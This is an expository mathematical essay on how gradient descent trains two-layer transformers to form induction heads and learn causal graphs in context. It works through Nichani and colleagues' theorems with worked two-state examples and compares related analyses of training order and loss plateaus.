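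Two assumptions about $\pi$ turn this into a number. Every transition probability must exceed $\gamma/S$ for some $\gamma > 0$, so any two rows overlap by at least $\gamma$ and $\alpha \le 1 - \gamma$. The rows of $\pi$ must also differ enough from $\mu_\pi$ that the mutual information with the parent is at least $\gamma^2/S$. Together they give

$$g_{i,p(i)} - g_{ij} \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\, I_{\chi^2}(s_i; s_{p(i)} \mid \pi) \ge \frac{\gamma^3}{2S}$$

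for each $\pi$, and the lower bound survives averaging.

The prior used in the paper's experiments does not strictly meet these conditions. Nichani and colleagues draw each row of $\pi$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors, which sometimes produces entries arbitrarily close to zero. They note that a Dirichlet prior can meet the assumptions with probability 0.99, but the theorem requires probability 1. This looks like a technicality, since rare matrices that violate the assumptions should have little effect on an average.

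### A two-state example

The formula for $g$ is easy to evaluate for a chain with two tokens in which each token repeats with probability $(1+\lambda)/2$ and switches with probability $(1-\lambda)/2$. The number $\lambda$ is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. Both tokens have frequency one half, and the correlation between tokens $k$ steps apart is $\lambda^k$. Writing tokens as $\sigma = \pm1$, the formula in the paper's appendix gives

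$$g_{i,i-k}(\pi) = \sum_{\sigma,\sigma'} \tfrac14\,(1 + \lambda\sigma\sigma')(1 + \lambda^k\sigma\sigma') - 1 = \lambda^{k+1} .$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is $+0.6$ for half the sequences and $-0.6$ for the other half. A token then repeats 80% of the time when $\lambda = +0.6$ and 20% of the time when $\lambda = -0.6$. This prior satisfies all of the paper's assumptions for any $\gamma$ below 0.4. The example is not in the paper, but its numbers follow from the paper's definitions.

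| Steps back | $g$ if $\lambda = 0.6$ | $g$ if $\lambda = -0.6$ | Average $g$ | χ²-mutual information given $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (the parent) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |

The parent leads by 0.23, much more than the guaranteed margin of just under 0.016. The columns for $g$ and the mutual information agree only at the parent. Three steps back, $g$ is larger than the mutual information, and two steps back it is zero although the tokens are dependent. So the claim in the paper's abstract that the gradient "encodes the mutual information between tokens" is a little loose. Gradient descent gets the same answer as the oracle algorithm without computing the same table.

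Conditioning on $\pi$ is essential in this example. If we pooled all the sequences and counted pairs, we would find no relation between neighbouring tokens, because the repeating and switching sequences cancel. Tokens two steps apart would have a correlation of 0.36, since $\lambda^2$ is the same for both kinds of sequence. Without conditioning on $\pi$, the oracle algorithm would therefore choose the grandparent. The gradient does not have this problem because the token to be predicted comes from the same $\pi$ as the context.

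### Why a token must not repeat too often

The top row of the table is a potential problem. The causal mask lets a position attend to itself, and a token always has maximal mutual information with itself, so the bound that deals with the other positions is useless here. At a token's own position, the formula gives

$$g_{ii} = \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_s \pi(s \mid s)\right] - 1 ,$$

which depends on how often tokens repeat.

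Nichani and colleagues deal with this through their constant-mean assumption, under which $\pi(s' \mid s)$ averages $1/S$ over the prior for every pair of tokens, including $s' = s$. Averaged over all sequences, a token then follows itself no more often than chance, so $g_{ii} = 0$. This also keeps roots from attending to themselves.

If $\lambda$ is always $+0.6$, the assumption fails. $g$ is 0.6 at the token's own position and 0.36 at the parent, so the first layer learns to copy each token to its own position. The second layer then attends to earlier copies of the current token and predicts a repeat. With the second layer's strength at $\log 4$, it gives the repeat its true probability, 80%. The model would reach the lowest possible loss without learning the causal graph, because with a single fixed $\pi$ there is nothing to learn from the context.

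Mixed priors are more troublesome. If $\lambda$ is $+0.6$ for 90% of the sequences and $-0.6$ for the rest, $g$ is 0.48 at the token's own position and 0.36 at the parent. Algorithm 1 would again choose self-attention, this time mistakenly, because predicting a repeat is wrong for most tokens in the sequences with $\lambda = -0.6$, and the model could have recognised those sequences from the context. The two values of $g$ are equal when 80% of the sequences have $\lambda = +0.6$. Below 80%, $g$ is larger at the parent, although the mean is constant only at 50%. The constant-mean assumption is therefore stronger than stage one needs. Stage one only needs the expected value of $\sum_s \pi(s \mid s) - 1$ to be below the parent's mutual information by more than the error terms.

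A further assumption, symmetry, is that relabelling the tokens does not change the distribution of $\pi$. The stage-one argument does not use symmetry when $A^{(2)}$ starts as a multiple of the identity. In stage two, symmetry keeps $A^{(2)}$ simple enough to describe with a single number.

### Why the second layer cannot start at zero

If $\beta_0 = 0$, the second layer does not use the first layer's copies, and $A^{(1)}$ stays at zero throughout stage one. This also holds without the approximation in Lemma 3, because the exact gradient contains $A^{(2)}$ as a factor too.

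The sign of $\beta_0$ also matters. If it were negative, the second layer would attend slightly less to positions whose copies match the current token, and training would move the first layer's attention away from the parents. Starting at a positive multiple of the identity therefore slightly biases the model toward the solution.

The paper doesn't discuss how large this hint must be, but symmetry gives an answer. Suppose $A^{(2)}$ starts as some other small matrix. Relabelling the tokens leaves the data unchanged, so after averaging over the prior, only the matrix's average diagonal entry and average off-diagonal entry matter. The diagonal average minus the off-diagonal average replaces $\beta_0$ in Lemma 3. For a random matrix with independent, identically distributed entries, symmetric around zero, this difference is as likely to be negative as positive. Stage one freezes $A^{(2)}$, so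 about half of these random starts would push the first layer's weights in the wrong direction.

### From averaging to copying

Written out for a single entry, Lemma 3 says that the score $A^{(1)}_{ij}$ grows at a rate proportional to

$$\beta_0\, w_{ij}\left(g_{ij} - \sum_{l \le i} w_{il}\, g_{il}\right).$$

A position's score rises if its $g$ is above the row's average, weighted by the current attention. In the two-state example with $\lambda = \pm 0.6$, position 20 starts with a weight of 0.05 on each of the 20 positions, and the average is about 0.03. The difference in brackets is then about 0.33 for the parent and 0.10 for the token three steps back, so both scores rise, but the parent's rises faster. Once the parent has about a third of the attention, the average exceeds 0.13, which is the $g$ of the token three steps back, and that token's score starts to fall.

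The values $g_{ij}$ stay the same throughout stage one, up to the error term, because $\beta_0$ is so small that the second layer's attention remains almost uniform whatever the first layer does. Each row of $A^{(1)}$ therefore evolves independently of the others, and the first gradient already has its largest entry at the parent in every row that has one, so the later steps only sharpen the attention.

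The proof uses about $T^2 \log T / (\eta_1 \beta_0)$ gradient descent steps, up to a constant that depends on $\gamma$ and $S$. One factor of $T$ arises because each position has only about $1/T$ of the second layer's attention, and so only that much influence on the prediction. Another comes from the factor $w_{ij}$, since the parent may begin with as little as $1/T$ of the first layer's attention. Progress slows again towards the end because, as the parent's weight approaches 1, the average approaches the parent's own $g$ and the difference in brackets vanishes.

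After that many steps, the first layer's attention satisfies

$$w_{i,p(i)} \ge 1 - O\!\left(\frac1T\right) \ \text{if } i \text{ has a parent}, \qquad \left|w_{ij} - \frac1i\right| \lesssim \frac{T \log T}{\sqrt{T_{\text{eff}}}\; i^2} \ \text{if } i \text{ is a root.}$$

Positions with a parent copy it almost perfectly. Roots late enough in the sequence still average over all positions up to their own. In a finite sequence, the gradient for roots is not exactly zero, and early roots can drift from this average. With $T_{\text{eff}} = T = 10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the bound barely constrains roots in about the first 900 positions.

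For a Markov chain, $A^{(1)}$ is now a previous-token head, but the loss has hardly changed. $A^{(2)}$ is still $\beta_0 I$, so each predicted probability differs from the token's frequency in the context by at most $e^{\beta_0} - 1$, or about 0.00003 for a chain of 1,000 tokens.

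## How the second layer sharpens, and what the theorem guarantees

When stage two starts, the first layer already copies parents, but the second layer barely uses the copies. Gradient descent now trains $A^{(2)}$, which has $S^2$ entries, or 100 for an alphabet of ten. Because the data are symmetric, Nichani and colleagues can replace all these entries with one number.

### A single number for the second layer

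Relabelling the tokens doesn't change the distribution of the data, and the starting matrix $\beta_0 I$ treats all tokens alike. The gradient therefore has one value in every diagonal entry and another in every off-diagonal entry. These two values are also linked. Adding a constant to every entry of $A^{(2)}$ raises the scores of all positions equally, because the mixture that each position has copied sums to 1, and the softmax ignores such a change. So the gradient has no component in that direction, which leaves only multiples of $I - \frac1S \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Throughout stage two,

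$$A^{(2)} = \beta I - \frac{\beta - \beta_0}{S}\,\mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top .$$

The paper's main text has a plus sign here, but the appendix has the correct minus sign. The second term is one of those constants, so it doesn't affect the output. Second-layer attention to position $i$ is proportional to $e^{\beta z_i}$, where $z_i$ is again the fraction of what position $i$ has copied that is the current token.

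In the sequence C A B A C A B A, with the previous position as the parent, the current token is the final A, and earlier As were followed twice by B and once by C. Positions 3, 5 and 7 have copied an A, so each has weight $e^\beta$. Positions 1, 2, 4 and 6 have copied something else, so each has weight 1. The task draws the last token at random, so the last position is a root and has copied an average of the whole sequence. Half of that average is A, so the last position has weight $e^{\beta/2}$. The predicted probability of B is therefore $2e^\beta / (3e^\beta + e^{\beta/2} + 4)$.

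| $\beta$ | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.269 | 0.337 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.290 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.643 | 0.324 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.665 | 0.333 | 0.002 |
| Exact count | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

At $\beta = 0$ the model predicts the frequency of each token in the context, and by $\beta = 5$ its prediction is close to the exact count. Most of the remaining 3% on A comes from the last position attending to itself.

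A larger $\beta$ is not always better. The add-one estimate (one half for B, one third for C and one sixth for A) is optimal when every possible row of $\pi$ is equally likely in advance, and the row for $\beta = 2$ is closer to it than the row for $\beta = 5$. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect. At finite strength, an induction head mixes the counts after exact matches with cruder counts, much as older language models did with Jelinek–Mercer smoothing. As the weights grow, the head approaches counting exact matches alone.

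### Why $\beta$ grows

For a given current token $s$, let $m(s')$ be the average of $z_i$ over the positions that hold $s'$, weighted by the second layer's attention. Ignoring the small constant inside the logarithm, the rate at which the loss falls as $\beta$ increases is the average of

$$\sum_{s'} \big(\pi(s' \mid s) - f(s')\big)\, m(s').$$

So a larger $\beta$ helps if the model gives too little probability to tokens that tend to sit at matching positions. In a long Markov chain this is always the case. The prediction there is close to

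$$f(s') = (1-w)\,\mu_\pi(s') + w\,\pi(s' \mid s), \qquad w = \frac{(e^\beta - 1)\,\mu_\pi(s)}{1 + (e^\beta-1)\,\mu_\pi(s)},$$

a mixture of the overall token frequencies and the correct answer. The model underestimates exactly those tokens that are more common after $s$ than elsewhere, and these are also the tokens with the largest $m(s')$.

At $\beta = 0$, the loss falls per unit of $\beta$ by $1/S$ times the χ²-mutual information between a token and its parent, the same quantity that sets the parent's value in stage one. For the two-token chain that repeats or switches 80% of the time, this rate is $0.36/2 = 0.18$. At $\beta = 5$ it is about 0.0001. The rate shrinks roughly as $e^{-2\beta}$, so with a fixed learning rate, $\beta$ grows about half as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

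Nichani and colleagues extend this to graphs with many roots. They show that in the limit of long sequences, the gradient is a sum of $f$-divergences, for a convex $f$ that depends on $\beta$, and so cannot be negative. They then show that this limit is at least $\frac12\gamma^8 S^{-6} e^{-2\beta}$.

In a finite sequence the counts are noisy. The proof bounds the resulting error in the gradient by a constant times $e^\beta \sqrt{\log T}\, / \,T_{\text{eff}}^{1/4}$, which grows with $\beta$ while the gradient itself shrinks. The two bounds meet at a value $\beta^*$ given by

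$$e^{\beta^*} = C_{\gamma,S}\; T_{\text{eff}}^{1/12}\, (\log T)^{-1/6}.$$

Until $\beta$ reaches $\beta^*$, the error can cancel at most half of the lower bound, so each step raises $\beta$ by at least $\frac14\gamma^8 S^{-6} e^{-2\beta}$ times the learning rate. The analyst chooses the number of steps so that training ends at $\beta^*$; the proof doesn't show that the gradient reverses after that. Reaching $\beta^*$ takes at most $T_{\text{eff}}^{1/6}/\eta_2$ steps, up to constants and logarithms.

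$\beta$ reaches the order of $\log T_{\text{eff}}$, but the factor of one twelfth keeps it small even for long chains. Ignoring the constant and the power of $\log T$, $\beta^* \approx 1.15$ for a chain of a million tokens, and reaching $\beta = 5$ would take $e^{60}$ tokens, or about $10^{26}$.

### Theorem 1

The lowest possible loss, $L^*$, is the average entropy of the transition probabilities. Suppose that the prior over $\pi$ satisfies the paper's assumptions, that enough positions have a parent and none has more than one, and that $T_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds some polynomial in $1/\gamma$ and $S$. Then one can choose the smoothing constant, the learning rates and the number of steps in each stage so that Algorithm 1 ends with

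$$L(\hat\theta) - L^* \lesssim \frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_{i,p(i)} \ge 1 - O\!\left(\frac1T\right) \text{ for every } i \text{ with a parent.}$$

Here $w_{i,p(i)}$ is the first layer's attention from position $i$ to its parent, and $c$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $\gamma$ or $S$. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a factor polynomial in $1/\gamma$ and $S$.

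Stage one gives the second inequality, and stage two adds the first. As $T_{\text{eff}}$ grows, the loss approaches that of a predictor that knows $\pi$, though it may do so extremely slowly. The exponent in the appendix is $\gamma/24$, where the 24 is the 12 from $\beta^*$ times another factor of 2. The $\gamma$ comes from the roots, which have copied an average that contains some of every token. Even when they should be ignored, they have a weight of about $e^{\beta\mu_\pi(s)}$, which is not much less than $e^\beta$ if the current token is very common.

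For the two-token example, $\gamma$ is just under 0.4, so the exponent is about $1/60$. Making the sequence ten times longer lowers the bound by about 4%, and halving the bound requires a sequence $2^{60}$ times as long, again ignoring logarithms.

Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, work out how well any method can predict the next state of an unknown chain. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. The average of this divergence is also the excess loss in Theorem 1. If the chain is reversible and the influence of past states fades reasonably fast, adding 1 to each count achieves an error of order $S^2/T$, even for the worst such chain. Their sequences end with a token from the chain instead of a random one, but that can't explain the difference between $1/T$ and $1/T^{1/60}$.

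The paper's appendix suggests that the proof technique is to blame rather than the circuit, but I wouldn't conclude that without a matching lower bound.

The appendix sketches a version of the proof that uses a finite number of training sequences, $N$, instead of the population loss. A finite sample breaks the symmetry between tokens, so $A^{(2)}$ no longer moves along a single line. Nichani and colleagues therefore replace stage two with one large gradient step on fresh sequences, with a learning rate that takes $\beta$ straight to $\beta^*$. They conclude that $N$ of order $T_{\text{eff}} \log T$ is enough. But a single step doesn't have to end at $\beta^*$, because the sign of later gradients no longer matters. If the step ended at $\beta = \log(T_{\text{eff}})/(2\gamma)$, the paper's bound on the prediction error would fall to about $T_{\text{eff}}^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

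### Chains, stars and trees

The effective sequence length is $T$ divided by the largest number of leaves in any one tree, where a leaf is a position that is not the parent of any other position. It equals $T$ for a Markov chain and for separate pairs in which each odd position is the parent of the next, because in both cases every tree has a single leaf.

In a star, position 1 is the parent of every position from 2 to $T-1$, which makes $T-2$ leaves. $T_{\text{eff}}$ is therefore barely above 1 however long the sequence is, and the theorem guarantees nothing. If the rows of $\pi$ are independent, no other method could do much better, because every token between the first and the last is drawn from the same row, $\pi(\cdot \mid s_1)$, and the context contains almost no information about the other rows. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the random last token differs from $s_1$ 90% of the time,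 and predicting the next token then requires one of those other rows.

For other graphs, counting leaves can be too pessimistic. Suppose the parent of position $i$ is $i/2$, rounded down, which makes a binary tree. With 1,023 positions it has 512 leaves, so $T_{\text{eff}}$ is about 2. Yet tokens on distant branches are almost independent, and together they contain many examples of each transition. The appendix has a finer measure,

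$$T_{\text{eff}}(\lambda) = \frac{T^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lambda^{d(i,j)}},$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of edges between two positions and $\lambda$ is the factor by which correlations shrink per edge. For this tree and $\lambda = 0.6$, it is over 100. Nichani and colleagues prove that $T_{\text{eff}}(\lambda)$ is at least $(1-\lambda)\,T_{\text{eff}}$, and state the theorem with the simpler quantity.

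### Theorem 2: unfamiliar transition matrices

Theorem 2 applies the trained model to a transition matrix $\tilde\pi$ that need not resemble any in the training data. The only condition is that all its entries are at least $\gamma/S$. With probability at least 0.99 over the sequence,

$$\sup_{s'} \left| f_{\hat\theta}(s_{1:T})_{s'} - \tilde\pi(s' \mid s_T) \right| \lesssim \frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}} .$$

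This follows from what the weights contain after training. The first layer stores the parents and the second stores $\beta$, and neither stores any transition probabilities. The formula for the prediction in terms of counts holds for every $\pi$, so the proof only has to show that the counts are accurate. (Its last line omits a square root, which changes the constant $c$ but not the form of the result.)

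A model trained only on the symmetric two-token chains would therefore also work when B follows A 80% of the time and follows B 70% of the time. It would work even if the rows of $\tilde\pi$ were identical, in which case counting what follows A gives the same answer as counting everything. But the causal graph has to stay the same, because a model trained on Markov chains would still copy the previous token if each token instead depended on the one two steps back.

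The theorem also relies on a new transition matrix for each training sequence. If training uses a limited set of chains, a transformer with enough free weights can memorise them. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a transition between memorising the training chains and learning to estimate new ones from the context. The reduced model can memorise little, because training changes only $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$.

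### The remaining assumptions

Requiring every transition probability to exceed $\gamma/S$ makes the influence of earlier tokens fade along the chain, so that empirical frequencies stabilize. It also makes every token appear often enough to be counted. A token that makes up one in 10,000 of the tokens usually has no earlier occurrence in a context of 1,000. Finally, the bound makes the parent distinguishable from other positions. If each sequence ran through A, B and C in a fixed cycle, the tokens one, four and seven steps back would always be equal. Training would then not favor the parent over the other two positions, though copying any of the three would lead to the same prediction.

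A further assumption, non-degeneracy, is that the rows of $\pi$ differ from the stationary distribution by a minimum amount:

$$\sum_s \|\pi(\cdot \mid s) - \mu_\pi\|_2^2 \ge \gamma^2/S .$$

If all rows were identical, the tokens would be independent and the gradients of both layers would approach zero as the sequences grow longer. The loss would still be near its minimum, because token frequencies would be the right prediction, but the first layer would not learn the graph.

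The theorem also requires at least a fraction $\gamma$ of positions to have a parent. A large effective sequence length can't replace this condition. A graph of 1,000 positions with no edges consists of 1,000 trees with one leaf each, so $T_{\text{eff}} = 1{,}000$, but the sequence contains no transitions to count.

The uniformly random last token looks more like a convenience. It is independent of the rest of the sequence, so the proof can average over the two separately, and its uniform distribution gives every row of $\pi$ equal weight in the loss. If the last token came from the chain, the formulas would be messier, but the same counting rule would solve the task.

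Without the symmetry assumption, different entries of $A^{(2)}$ would grow at different rates, and $\beta$ would no longer describe the second layer. In stage one, the constant-mean assumption prevents tokens from attending to themselves.

### A test on random graphs

Nichani and colleagues tested the claim about the first layer on 20 random causal graphs, with three tokens and 20 positions. Each position had a one-half probability of being a root, and otherwise its parent was a random earlier position. After training, the average attention from a position to its parent was 0.837 (standard deviation 0.054 across graphs), compared with about 0.14 for uniform attention. Attention to the parent was high throughout the sequence, not only at early positions with few alternatives.

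This is good evidence that gradient descent finds the graph, but it is a weak test of the theorem. For $T = 20$, even a chain has $\beta^* \approx 0.25$ if we ignore the constant and the logarithm, and with a $\beta$ this small the model would do little more than count tokens. The value 0.837 also fits $1 - O(1/T)$ with a constant of about 3, but a single sequence length cannot show how attention changes with $T$.

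The single-parent experiments also depart from the theorem's conditions. All the weights start at zero, and training updates the full attention and output matrices, not just $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$. The main experiments use ten tokens and draw each row of $\pi$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, so about half of all transition probabilities are below 0.001. Such matrices don't satisfy the lower bound for any useful value of $\gamma$, but the large trained weights are still in the two blocks that the reduced model trains.

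## The order in which the two heads form

Algorithm 1 trains the first layer before the second because Nichani and colleagues chose that order. In other analyses of induction heads, the second layer learns first.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, study tokens with several parents. They train a feed-forward part first, then the first attention layer, then the second. They also chose this order themselves. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, prove their result for training the output weights first, then the second layer, then the first. They chose the order too, although their experiments support it. Muşat and colleagues train all the weights together from zero and derive the same order as Bietti and colleagues, with a training time that grows with the square of the context length. Edelman and colleagues derive that the second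 layer comes before the first in the first two gradient steps of a small model.

| Analysis | Order | Imposed or derived? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | first layer, second layer | imposed | fixed output, second layer weakly matched |
| Chen and colleagues | feed-forward part, first layer, second layer | imposed | first-layer heads that favour different positions |
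| Bietti and colleagues | output, second layer, first layer | imposed in the proof, supported by experiments | random embeddings |
| Muşat and colleagues | output, second layer, first layer | derived | all weights at zero |
| Edelman and colleagues | second layer, first layer | derived for two steps | fixed output, uniform weights |

### Training from the output backwards

Predicting the data in Bietti and colleagues' paper requires both fixed knowledge and knowledge from the context. In every sequence, most characters follow the same Markov chain, estimated from Shakespeare with an alphabet of 65 characters. Each of a few "trigger" characters is always followed by its own output character, which is drawn afresh for each sequence. A model can store the Shakespeare statistics in its weights, but it has to find the output characters in the context. After a trigger's first occurrence, two-layer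 transformers predicted its output with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% if they varied. One-layer transformers reached about 55%.

For the analysis, the paper simplifies the transformer but keeps the ordinary residual stream. The embeddings are frozen random vectors with $d = 128$ dimensions, and two such vectors have an inner product of only about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.09. The first layer's value matrix is also random and frozen. It maps a token's vector to one nearly orthogonal to the original, so the second layer can distinguish a token from a copy of that token. This randomness keeps the layers' outputs apart, roughly as separate slots do in the disentangled transformer.

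The trained matrices then act as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top, \qquad v_j^\top W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij} .$$

An induction head needs three pairings, each made by a different matrix. The first layer's attention matrix pairs each position with the one before it. The second layer's attention matrix pairs each trigger with its copied version. The output matrix pairs each token the second head retrieves with the prediction of that token.

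Why would gradient descent store the right pairs? Suppose a matrix receives a vector $x$ and should help to predict the token $y$. One gradient descent step changes it in the direction

$$\sum_k P(y = k)\; w_k\, (\mu_k - \hat\mu_k)^\top ,$$

where $w_k$ is the output vector of token $k$, $\mu_k$ is the average of $x$ when the answer is $k$, and $\hat\mu_k$ is the average of $x$ weighted by how strongly the model predicts $k$. At the start the model predicts all tokens about equally, so if they are equally common, $\hat\mu_k$ is simply the overall average. Anything that appears in $x$ regardless of the answer cancels, and only what distinguishes $k$ from other answers remains.

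With uniform attention, $x$ is an average of the whole context. When a trigger recurs, its output is certain to be in that context, whereas other tokens are no more common than usual. The average $x$ for answer $k$ therefore contains a little extra of $k$, and a single step on the output matrix stores the right pairs. The gradient on the second layer then favors attention to positions that hold the correct output. Such a position comes after a trigger, so the average that the first layer has copied there includes the trigger, and the second layer learns to match it. Once it does, the gradient on the first layer favors copying only the previous token instead of an average. Theorem 3 of the paper states, informally, that one step on each matrix in this order is enough to build the circuit. It assumes the population loss and a simplified setting with nearly orthogonal embeddings.

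To test the order, Bietti and colleagues trained on the trigger outputs alone and froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps. The attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen, but the output matrix learned the right pairs while both attention matrices were frozen, though accuracy stayed low. The second layer's attention was easier to learn with the first layer's frozen than the other way round. Still, training the two together seemed to help, so these runs don't show that one layer finishes learning before the other begins.

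The previous-token head formed much sooner in the first 64 positions than at later positions. The paper's explanation is that finding a trigger's first occurrence is enough, which usually comes early in the sequence. Lemma 3 suggests another reason. The parent of position $i$ starts with $1/i$ of the attention, and its score grows in proportion to that share, so scores in early rows grow faster at first, even in data without triggers.

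When all layers trained on all tokens, the model learned the Shakespeare statistics well before the induction head. Using fewer triggers, or only rare ones, delayed the induction head further, apparently because the output matrix had fewer examples to learn from.

### A weak match before a sharp copy

The orders in the table conflict less than they appear to. Nichani and colleagues fix the output, so their order has no output stage. They also start the second layer at $\beta_0 I$, which is the weak match that the second step produces in Bietti and colleagues' proof in *Birth of a Transformer*. In both papers, the second layer has a weak match before the first layer learns to copy the parent sharply. Nichani and colleagues then follow the second layer until its match is strong too, whereas Bietti and colleagues' proof ends after one step on each matrix.

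What would happen if both layers of the reduced model started at zero and trained together? The approximation behind Lemma 3 gives an answer that is in neither paper. For small $\beta$, and ignoring noise in the counts, the loss is

$$L \approx L_0 - \frac{\beta}{ST} \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, g_{ij} ,$$

where $L_0$ is the loss when $\beta = 0$. At $\beta = 0$ only the second layer can move. The slope in $\beta$ is proportional to the average of $g$ under the first layer's attention, which isn't zero even when that attention is uniform.

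The second layer's initial slope is small, though. In the earlier example with two tokens and $\lambda = \pm 0.6$, a perfect previous-token head makes each position contribute 0.36 to this average. Under uniform attention, position $i$ contributes only about $0.56/i$, because positions an odd number of steps back each get just $1/i$ of the weight. For a chain of 1,000 tokens, the slope is about 0.002 instead of 0.18. So the second layer would start learning first, very slowly, and its progress would give the first layer a gradient. As the first layer's attention sharpened, the second layer's slope would grow about a hundredfold.

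Training both layers together could also make a slightly negative $\beta$ positive before the first layer has moved far in the wrong direction, whereas Algorithm 1 leaves $\beta$ negative throughout stage one.

### Attention that lags behind the output

The reduced model doesn't have to learn its output, so it may hide a real constraint on the order in which the heads form. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, prove that a constraint on the order of learning exists in a simpler problem. Their one-layer model reads a string of symbols from an alphabet of size $d$ and decides whether it contains a particular target symbol. The model has one attention score and one output weight per symbol. The attention scores have a useful gradient only if the output weights already distinguish the target from the other symbols.

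Suppose attention starts uniform and the initial output weights don't depend on the target. Taking one gradient step on the attention and then training the output weights for any length of time leaves the error above a fixed constant for at least one target, whatever the step size. If the output weights take one step first, a single large attention step followed by more training of the output weights can make the error as small as desired. When both were trained jointly with $d = 50$, the output weights separated while the attention had barely moved.

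In one of the paper's experiments, which is close to the induction task, the first layer is a perfect previous-token head from the start, so only the second layer's attention and the output need training. Training the attention first and the output second gave 26% accuracy. One training step on the output followed by one on the attention gave 100%, although the loss stayed high until the output had trained further.

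The rule has an exception among the paper's tasks. When the string had to contain two target symbols and the model had four heads, training only the attention reached 94%, compared with 93% for the output-first plan. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that random output weights may have favoured a target symbol in some heads by chance. A wide model could therefore depend less on the order than a narrow one.

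### Plateaus on Markov chains

Ordinary training updates all the weights at once, and the order in which the heads form shows up as plateaus in the loss. The transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained briefly gave every token equal probability, then plateaued at predictions based on token frequencies, and then suddenly switched to counting which tokens had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

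The first change fits the output-first accounts. With uniform attention, a model can predict token frequencies as soon as its output translates the averaged tokens into predictions. Nichani and colleagues' reduced model starts with that translation in place, so its training begins at the second phase.

Edelman and colleagues conclude that the simpler solution the model uses in the middle phase probably delays the correct one. They varied how much useful information the token frequencies in the training chains contain, from all of it to none. Transformers trained on chains with uninformative token frequencies learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

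That conclusion would need a qualification if the chains were symmetric two-token chains with a uniformly distributed repeat probability, because the parent would then also be more informative. The χ²-mutual information between neighbouring tokens is $\lambda^2$ for any two-token chain, which averages 1/3 for those symmetric chains but 1/6 when the two rows of $\pi$ are independent and uniform. Part of the gain in speed could then come from a stronger signal for the first layer.

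The paper's theory uses a minimal model without softmax. A matrix $W$ compares the current token with earlier ones, as the second layer does, and $v_j$ is the weight the first layer gives to the token $j-1$ steps back. The current token therefore has weight $v_1$, and a previous-token head has a large $v_2$. All entries of $W$ start equal, and so do all the $v_j$. The model is trained with a margin loss, which penalises it until the correct token's score leads by a set amount.

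For two tokens, the first gradient step raises the diagonal of $W$ about four times as much as the off-diagonal, so the second layer begins to match equal tokens. The same step changes $v_j$ roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{(t-j+1)(t-j+2)}{2}$$

for a sequence of length $t$. This is largest for $v_1$ and falls smoothly with distance, without singling out the parent. Only the second step, with $W$ already slightly diagonal, makes $v_2$ the largest.

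This also suggests a cause for the plateau. If $W$ is still nearly uniform and $v_1$ is the largest of the $v_j$, the model counts token frequencies. In the minimal model, a slow second layer therefore delays the first and pushes it towards this simpler solution. When token frequencies carry no information, the strong preference for $v_1$ disappears. But the minimal model spends little or no time on the plateau, and Edelman and colleagues say the evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in full transformers.

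In the calculation, two gradient steps favour not only the parent but also the tokens three, five and seven positions back, which don't help with the task. The quantity $g$ from Nichani and colleagues' proof has the same pattern. For a token $k$ positions back in any two-token chain, it equals $\lambda^{k+1}$, and with independent uniform rows its averages for one to five positions back are 0.167, 0, 0.067, 0 and 0.036. Edelman and colleagues did see this alternation in the first layer of full transformers, shortly before the second drop in the loss. This is fairly good evidence that the first layer of an ordinary transformer responds to a similar signal, since a head that simply preferred recent tokens would not skip every other token.

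### Why the loss is nearly flat on a plateau

A plateau could arise because the weights have hardly moved from their starting values, but *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* shows that the loss also has flat regions further along in training, at sub-n-gram solutions. Its data are chains of order $k$, in which each token depends on the $k$ before it. A sub-n-gram solution matches fewer than $k$ of these tokens when it counts what came next. In an ordinary Markov chain, where $k = 1$, the only such solution matches no earlier tokens and just counts how often each token occurs.

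The argument starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a weight $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb E\left[\sum_{s'} \big(f_\theta(s') - P(s' \mid \text{context}, \pi)\big)\, \frac{\partial \log f_\theta(s')}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

The first factor is the model's error, and the second is how its prediction changes with the weight $\theta$. In the chain that repeats 80% of the time, the true probability of A is 80% after an A and 20% after a B. A model that always predicts A with probability 50% is therefore 30 points too low after an A and 30 points too high after a B. If the second factor doesn't depend on the current token, these errors cancel in the average, so a small change in the weight brings no first-order improvement even though every prediction is wrong.

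The same holds for longer matches. If the response depends only on $\pi$ and the last $m$ tokens, and the model correctly predicts the next token given those $m$, the gradient is zero. Most of the proof shows that certain hand-built weights satisfy this condition. At those weights, the second layer attends almost entirely to positions where the last $m$ tokens match. A softmax weight close to zero also has a derivative close to zero, so the other positions barely contribute. The first-layer heads for fetching further tokens output zero, and the second-layer weights for using those tokens are also zero, so changing either set alone has no effect, as with the two halves of the induction circuit.

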